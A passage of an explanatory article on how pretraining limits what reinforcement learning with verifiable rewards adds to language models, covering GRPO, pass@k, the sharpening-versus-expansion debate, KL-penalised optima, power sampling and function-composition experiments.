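# How pretraining shapes what reinforcement learning can add to language models

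## How language models are trained in stages, and how a base model is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train one in stages. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the network to predict a very large body of existing text. Later stages make it more useful, and the most important of these for mathematics, programming and long tasks is now reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RL of this kind shows the model no worked solutions. If the model learns only from its own attempts, how much does the base model (the network after pretraining) determine what RL can teach it?

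### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses text from outside the model, most of it written by people: web pages, encyclopedias, scientific papers, program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the next-token loss

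L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the text, x_t is the token that actually came next, and p_θ is the probability the model gave it. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (the logarithm is natural); at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. On text that was absent from the training data this average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. A wrong proof in the training text counts for as much as a right one.

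In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, for example, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. About 60% of the data was filtered web text and instruction data and 20% was mathematics, with smaller shares of Wikipedia and scientific papers. The share of mathematics is considerably larger than in a typical web-scale corpus.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. Developers continue training on a smaller, selected body of text, such as worked solutions or code, written by people or other models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe the stage as a bridge between the broad pretraining corpus and the narrow tasks of RL, and their experiments used mid-training data close to the problems that RL would later use. Changing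 the data can matter a lot. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 20.5% after training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, with no reward involved. The base model is the model at the end of mid-training, or at the end of pretraining if developers skip mid-training.

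Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before, though developers commonly compute it only over the answer, so the model learns to reproduce someone else's solution. People write some of these answers and stronger models write others; training on a stronger model's output is called distillation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists two further methods, preference training, which uses judgments about which of several answers is better, and RL with verifiable rewards. From here on, "RL" means RL with verifiable rewards.

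RL needs problems and a way to check answers, and it can do without solutions. For mathematics the check compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. Training raises the expected reward

J(θ) = E_x E_{y ∼ π_θ(·|x)} [r(x, y)],

that is, the average score r over problems x and over answers y, where the model itself generates the answers with the probabilities π_θ(y|x). The difference from the earlier stages sits in that subscript. In the next-token loss the text is fixed and the model moves towards it. In J the text comes out of the model, and an answer that the model practically never writes contributes practically nothing.

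*DeepSeekMath* compares several training methods by where their text comes from. SFT takes both the question and the answer from a data set, while RL takes only the question and samples answers from the current model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is in between. The model generates answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model is trained on those with the ordinary loss. In DeepSeek's comparison, answers sampled from the constantly updated model gave about the same results early in training as answers from the starting model, but clearly better results later, once the two models had become more different.

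Developers can change the order of these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that went from base model to RL with no SFT. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so roughly one attempt in six already succeeded before any RL. The run took 10,400 training steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese with English and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, first on thousands of example conversations, then with RL, then with more SFT on filtered outputs, and finally with a second round of RL.

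### One step of reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. A step begins with a problem and a group of G rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt sampled from the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem, R1-Zero 16. The checker gives each rollout a reward r_i, say 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The method then computes an advantage for each,

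A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

which is the reward's distance from the group average in units of the group's standard deviation. Finally the update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The single correct rollout is therefore strongly reinforced, and all its tokens are reinforced equally, including those in any unnecessary steps before the right answer.

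Large groups are normal in this method because the score of an attempt means something only next to its peers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how much one group teaches. With k correct rollouts out of G, the first update equals

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋),

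where s₊ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct rollouts more likely and s₋ the same for the incorrect ones. The factor in front is 0.5 when the group splits evenly. It drops to 0.24 for one success in 16, and to zero when all the rollouts agree.

Most versions also limit how much each step can change the model, so how close the model stays to its starting point depends partly on settings that developers choose. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion within one round of updates. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the usual limit of 20% lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Unlikely continuations therefore gain probability slowly, even when they lead to correct answers. DAPO raised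 the upper limit to 28% for this reason, and the first RL stage of R1 used a far looser one. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy, but DAPO dropped this penalty on the ground that a reasoning model has to drift a long way.

### Groups that teach nothing

The zero in that last formula matters most for the base model. If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the step changes nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Let p be the chance that a single rollout succeeds, and treat rollouts as independent. A group then contains both successes and failures with probability

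1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

| Success chance of one rollout (p) | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |

In the column for groups of 16, only about one group in 63 gives any signal at p = 0.001, so the trainer needs a thousand rollouts per useful group. At p = 0.1, four groups in five are useful. At p = 0.99, where the model almost always succeeds, only 15% are. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that the productive range between these extremes is wide: even with groups of 8, the chance of a mixed group is at least one half for any p from about 0.08 to 0.92.

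An all-correct group is a minor loss, since the model has little left to learn from that problem. An all-wrong group is more serious because, as *I-SDPO* (2026) notes, the model has failed to find any successful attempt. Two base models may both appear to fail a hard problem, but one at p = 0.001 has much better prospects under RL than one at p = 0.00001. The first will find a success fairly soon, and each success makes the next more likely. By the time p reaches 0.1, the signal arrives fifty times as often as it did at p = 0.001.

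Bay and Yearick estimated how common these silent groups are on real problems. They used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, with success rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same result (43% at size 8). They also call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. That seems a little strong for the 4% it never solved, because a problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand would show no success in 64 attempts about 94% of the time.

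The usual remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *DAPO* calls this dynamic sampling, and it keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this to a run that already had DAPO's other changes raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. The discarded rollouts still use computing time, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, also notes. The procedure also replaces a hopeless problem with an easier one, so it doesn't help the model solve the hopeless one. A trainer could instead keep attempting a single problem until both a success and a failure turn up. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That is about 10 attempts at p = 0.1 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001.

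The trouble comes partly from comparing rewards within groups. Some algorithms instead compare each reward with a fixed reference or with a second network's estimate, and these do update the model when every rollout fails. But such an update can only make the observed failures less likely. This shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs, and on a hard problem nearly all of those are wrong too.

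### Pass@k and coverage

The same arithmetic suggests what to measure in a base model before RL begins. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, which for a known success rate p is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When k equals the group size G, pass@k is the chance of a mixed group plus p^G, which is negligible for hard problems. Pass@16 on a hard problem is therefore almost exactly the chance that the model can learn something from a group of 16.

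The measure comes from research on programs that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. On three example problems in the paper, its single-attempt success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 84% on the second problem and about 5% on the third. With 100 attempts, the chance on the third rises to 39%.

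In practice nobody knows p. The obvious course is to estimate it from a sample and put the estimate into the formula, but the result is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and errors in the two directions do not cancel. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts instead, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures, and the estimate is right on average. With their own setting of n = 200 and k = 100, the problem with p = 0.005 has a true pass@100 of 0.39. The naive method would report about 0.33 on average.

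Benchmarks report the mean of pass@k over many problems, so two models with the same average can differ widely on individual problems. Say one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is still 50% and the second's is 99.9%. Under RL, the first model would get no signal from either problem, and the second would get one from almost every group of attempts.

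Pass@k becomes a less reliable measure of ability as k grows, because a model has more chances to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by reading the reasoning by hand. Among the AIME problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, five of the six they could judge had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On GSM8K the count was 24 of 25. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses explain only a minority of the rare successes. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using synthetic exercises, where they can require every intermediate step to be correct. Tests of computer code are also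 hard to pass by luck.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature and the prompt. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random, which lowers the quality of single attempts and increases their variety. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Bansal and colleagues show their base models eight solved examples before each question, while Yue and colleagues deliberately show none.

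Researchers want to know the base model's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good answers across the tasks of interest. Theorists have defined coverage formally, but in practice researchers usually use pass@k at a large k as a stand-in. This can miss successes that are rare but still sufficient for RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes three small models that had learned two simple operations on five-digit strings and then had to chain them. None produced a correct chain in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. RL left two of the models at zero and raised the third to a success rate of about 48%. The third model probably improved because it already had just enough coverage for RL to start, which the test had missed. The training logs later showed that, before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

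### Sharpening and expansion

Researchers can also use pass@k to distinguish two effects of RL, sharpening and expansion. In sharpening, RL raises the probability of answers that the base model could already produce. In expansion, RL lets the model reach answers that the base model would not have produced in any practical number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues turn this distinction into a test. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower at large k, while expansion raises pass@k at large k as well. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.05 to 0.6, pass@1 jumps but pass@256 stays at practically 100%, which is sharpening. Raising that chance from one in a million to 0.2 is expansion, because pass@256 goes from almost zero to almost 100%.

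The line between expansion and sharpening depends on how many attempts, k, count as "practical", and studies that disagree about RL do not always use the same k. An answer with probability 0.0001 appears within 128 attempts about 1% of the time and within 100,000 attempts almost always, so the same improvement can count as expansion in one study and sharpening in another. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

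Researchers hold three competing views of what RL adds. Yue and colleagues argue that current RL makes a model reliable at what its base model could already do, but doesn't extend its abilities further. Others argue that RL can teach new abilities, especially by combining skills that the base model had only separately, as in experiments by Yuan and colleagues that Qu summarises. Qu, like Zhang and colleagues, argues that the effect depends on the base model, with RL extending its abilities on tasks where it has the component skills and occasionally succeeds, and either sharpening existing abilities or achieving nothing on other tasks.

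## The view that RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable

If RL only sharpens a model, the base model should solve nearly everything that the RL model solves, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing open models before and after RL. For mathematics, they used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and included Llama-3.1-8B to check a different family. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME. They gave each model 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest. They made the same comparison for programming and for mathematics with pictures, where the starting models had already gone through some post-training.

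The pattern was much the same everywhere. The RL model was ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

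### How the curves cross

A model can get much better on average while losing problems altogether. Take an easier problem that the base model solves with probability 0.2 and a harder one that it solves with probability 0.02. Suppose RL raises the easier one to 0.9 and pushes the harder one down to 0. The averages over the two problems are then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
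| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The RL model's success rate is four times the base model's with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the ninth. After that, the RL model can't improve, because more attempts don't help on a problem it has no chance of solving.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that one starting model solved at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 attempts and never solved the other. Each half of the attempts gave nearly the same result, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The two problems share one network, so an update that helps with one can make the right approach to the other less likely.

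Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using six different RL algorithms. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10% to between 24% and 28%, while pass@256 barely changed, going from 69.1% to between 67.0% and 69.7%. Three of the six algorithms finished slightly above the base model on pass@256, so this comparison shows sharpening but not much narrowing. Narrowing appeared with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, while pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68% to 64%.

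Distillation gave different results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every k, and Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning while current RL cannot. That fits the training objectives, since distillation supplies text from outside and RL does not. But R1 is a far stronger model that had itself gone through RL, so the result shows only that the small base model lacked these ways of reasoning, not where R1 got them.

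*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more even comparison, training one base model on one data set with either supervised fine-tuning or RL. On Minerva, the RL model scored 41% with a single attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 67%, the base model 63% and the RL model 55%. Fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four.

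### One way of answering crowds out the others

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what went into Qwen's pretraining, which makes it hard to say what RL is amplifying. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical data. They included three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats: short programs in TinyGSM, programs in a different style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. This let them sort the models' answers by format and track each format's share during RL on grade-school problems.

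RL almost always drove the model to a single format. With all three sets in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs before the end of its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, switched to ordinary language instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better at answering in words, while the smaller one depends on the rigid structure of code. That is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because at the start of RL the larger model was also more accurate with TinyGSM-style programs, and ordinary language was its rarest format.

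RL can also amplify the less accurate format. Before RL, one small model gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL moved it to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started RL with similar shares, and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but RL amplified OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy dropped.

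RL also improved a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which had no other format to abandon. The gain came partly from following the conventions of its data more consistently. Models that had seen TinyGSM more often in pretraining also gained more from RL. Training on grade-school problems helped with harder ones too. One of the larger models went from 33% to 44% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, RL did little for single attempts but raised pass@64, which we would not expect from pure sharpening.

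Yue and colleagues found that loss of variety explains only part of the crossover. When they raised the sampling temperature of an RL model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### Answers kept, lost and gained

A benchmark average can hide many changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem. They gave each model 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and at least 1,024 in most other subjects, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed the check. They sorted the problems by whether the starting model, the RL model or both solved them.

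| RL model | Solved by both | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some losses and gains are due to chance. If two models both solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, the problem has a 23% probability of counting as lost and the same probability of counting as gained. But chance adds to both columns equally, so it can't produce the imbalance.

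The raw counts make RL look worse than it was, because the starting models had solved many more problems than they had missed. Nvidia's ProRL, which was trained with an unusually long RL run, failed about 7% of the 2,563 problems that its starting model had solved, and solved about 6% of the 841 that it hadn't. All the starting models in the table had also been through some post-training, in several cases distillation from R1, so their wide coverage doesn't come purely from pretraining.

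The gains in reliability were often large. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, against 12% for its starting model, and both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On a few tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even with many attempts. It led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts on a planning task called boxnet. Wu and colleagues suspect that RL had made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately, or at writing answers in the format that the checker accepts. Experiments on composing skills test the first idea directly.

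### The optimum under a penalty for drifting

There is also a mathematical argument for the sharpening view, based on the penalty for drifting that many RL methods use. Let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y) the probability after RL, and r(y) the reward. The penalised objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

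π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for q(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the whole expression into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The left-hand term doesn't depend on π. The sum on the right is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So the optimum is π*, in which each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

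With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, a success rate p becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

In other words, the odds of success grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A success rate of 0.01 becomes 0.9955, while one in a billion becomes only about 0.00002. Which problems RL can make reliable therefore depends on the base model's initial success rate. The dividing line is about one in 22,000, a rate that RL raises to one half.

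This result supports the view less than it may seem to. A language model gives every answer some probability above zero, so no answer is strictly out of reach under the formula. The bound also depends entirely on β. At β = 0.001, which both Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used in some runs, the factor is about 10 to the power of 434, and even the one-in-a-billion answer would be practically certain at the optimum.

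Training can also repeat the step by replacing the reference model with the current one, as ProRL did periodically. If each round reached its optimum at β = 0.1, the one-in-a-billion success rate would rise to 0.00002, then 0.33, then more than 0.999. Many runs, including DAPO and most of those that Yue and colleagues trained themselves, have no penalty.

The formula can't explain the crossover either. As Wu and colleagues point out, the exact optimum never lowers the success rate on any problem, so pass@k can't fall at any k. It also multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it can't explain why one format displaces another. Both effects must come from what the formula leaves out, such as using one network for all problems and basing updates on a few sampled attempts.

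Sampling is probably the more serious limit on rare answers. If DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million attempts of the R1-Zero run on one problem with a success rate of one in a billion, the chance of even one success would have been about 0.5%.

Experiments on the penalty have produced conflicting results. When Zhao and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some of its other formats, with about the same pass@1 and no decline in pass@64. Yue and colleagues found that training with β = 0.001 gave a similar pass@1 to training with no penalty, but a much lower pass@128. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither result is strong evidence about penalties in general.

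### Similar gains without training

Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are thin evidence, but the idea can be tested. If RL mostly shifts a model towards its own most probable answers, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve something similar without training.

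*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a method called power sampling, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to q(y)^α, where q(y) is the base model's probability of answer y. Usually α = 4, so an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose token A leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.4, and token B leads to three continuations with a total probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so it chooses B 69% of the time. Power sampling gives A the same weight but B only 3 × 0.2², so it chooses A 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a token that leads to one likely continuation over a token that leads to several less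 likely ones.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du instead generate an answer in blocks, and after each block they repeatedly pick a random position and regenerate everything after it. They keep or reject each new version by comparing its probability under the base model with that of the old one (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm), and no step uses the correct answer.

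For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem, they report:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL (GRPO on mathematics) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers 87% of RL's gain on MATH500 and beats RL on programming, which wasn't part of the RL training. Simply lowering the sampling temperature already gives two thirds of that MATH500 gain. At large k, power sampling also matches the base model's coverage, whereas the RL model falls behind.

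Power sampling's largest margin over RL in the paper was 60 points, on HumanEval with the small model Phi-3.5-mini. This result deserves less weight because RL had lowered the model's score from 21% to 13%.

Karan and Du estimate that the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another way to sample from the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, reduce computation by resampling mainly where the model is uncertain. They observe that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mostly at a few clustered decision points. The sharpening view is still the usual motivation for this work. For example, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, cites a growing body of evidence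 for it.

The effect seems to disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on AIME. Power sampling scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, against 13.3% for taking the most probable token at every step, and 10.0% against 11.1% on the problems from 2022 to 2024. It also left 22% of responses without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. A model's most probable answer to an easy problem is often right, but on a hard problem it may be a common mistake, which power sampling then amplifies. RL has the advantage here because its reward depends on the correct answer.

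### Whether success at large k is luck

The main objection to the crossover is that lucky guesses inflate pass@k when k is large.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's RL version of it and had a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times.

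The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. RL did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's training data, which consisted only of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

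They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability b. If a share s of the model's attempts is sound, the average reward is sa + (1 − s)b. The expected reward for sound attempts is (1 − s)(a − b) above that average, so in a large enough group their expected advantage is positive and training makes them more common. This argument is consistent with the sharpening view. If s is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, and if it is small, RL makes an existing way of reasoning more frequent. Wen and colleagues instead dispute how much sound reasoning the base model had to begin with.

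Several results suggest that lucky guesses don't fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. The RL model did slightly worse on this check, with valid reasoning on 23 of 25 grade-school problems and 4 of 6 AIME problems. The curves still crossed after they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The crossover also appears in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

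The judge is another weak point. Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is both accurate and complete, so a base model may fail because it skips steps. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself, but say they confirmed its reliability by hand on some of the hardest problems.

Guessing probably explains some of the losses that Wu and colleagues counted. Their benchmarks include SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The starting model for an earlier version of ProRL answered 101 of 433 questions correctly at least once in 2,048 attempts, and many of those correct answers must have been guesses. But only 26 of the 163 problems that this version lost came from SimpleQA.

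On balance, the objection weakens the claim for hard competition problems with numerical answers, where pass@1,024 probably overstates the base model's coverage. The objection doesn't explain the results for code.

### How firm the crossover is, and for which models

Yang's 2026 retest raises a different doubt. Two curves can cross by chance, especially on a benchmark with 30 problems, so Yang required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one passed at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing so many models.

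Those length limits mattered a lot. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, one 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to finish 31% of its attempts before RL and 12% after, and every unfinished answer counted as wrong. The curves didn't cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, with strong statistical evidence for the crossing.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers at about 10 to 60 attempts for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, but found no reliable loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with four variants of GRPO and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

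So the crossover is real in at least some models, although on average RL improved performance on hard problems too. The deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model could solve and the RL model no longer could. On these problems, the RL model kept returning to one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

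The largest models in these studies, including Yang's retest, have 32 billion parameters, so the studies don't show whether the crossover occurs in the much larger models that leading companies train. Within the tested range, larger models lost fewer problems. ProRL lost 175 at 1.5 billion parameters, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost 23 each. The benchmarks may explain part of this difference. The larger starting models already solved nearly all the mathematics problems within a few thousand attempts, which left RL little room to show a gain in coverage.

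## The view that RL teaches new abilities

If the starting model can solve almost all of a benchmark given enough attempts, RL has little to add. Researchers who think RL teaches new abilities believe this explains much of the evidence against their view. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL gives a model little incentive to build a skill it already has, so a fair test needs tasks that the model fails even with many attempts. They add that the sharpening view fits badly with older results, because game-playing systems such as AlphaZero started from scratch and learned winning strategies through RL, with no human games to imitate.

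The argument has three premises: the model could not in practice produce correct answers before RL, RL enabled it to do so without anyone supplying worked solutions, and the model can use what it learned on other problems.

### Single functions and their combinations

Nobody knows everything in a model's pretraining data, so Yuan and colleagues invented a task that can't have been in it. The model has to predict what a function does to a string of letters. They used 25 simple functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so the model can't tell from the name what a function does.

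Func_16 reduces each run of a repeated letter to a single letter, and a second function, the mirror function, appends a reversed copy of the string. Starting from "tiheass", func_16 gives "tiheas", and the mirror function then gives "tiheassaehit". In the opposite order, the mirror function gives "tiheassssaehit", and func_16 shortens it to "tiheasaehit". A model that knows both functions perfectly can still fail by applying them in the wrong order or by stopping after one. A third function, which replaces vowels with digits, would turn "tiheassaehit" into "t3h21ss12h3t".

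In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained Meta model, worked out the results of single functions from their code. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to recall what each function does from its name alone. The second stage used RL on nested functions, again without the code, and rewarded the model only when the final string was correct. The researchers built the training problems from one set of functions and the test problems from another, so the model never practised a combination that appeared in the test.

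RL on problems with two functions brought accuracy on new two-function problems to 64%. It also raised accuracy on problems with more functions than any in training, from about 5% to 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. After RL on single functions, the model reached about 90% with one function but stayed below 25% with two and near zero with three or more.

Supervised training on the two-function problems also failed. After repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model reached only 15% on problems with two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on problems with three.

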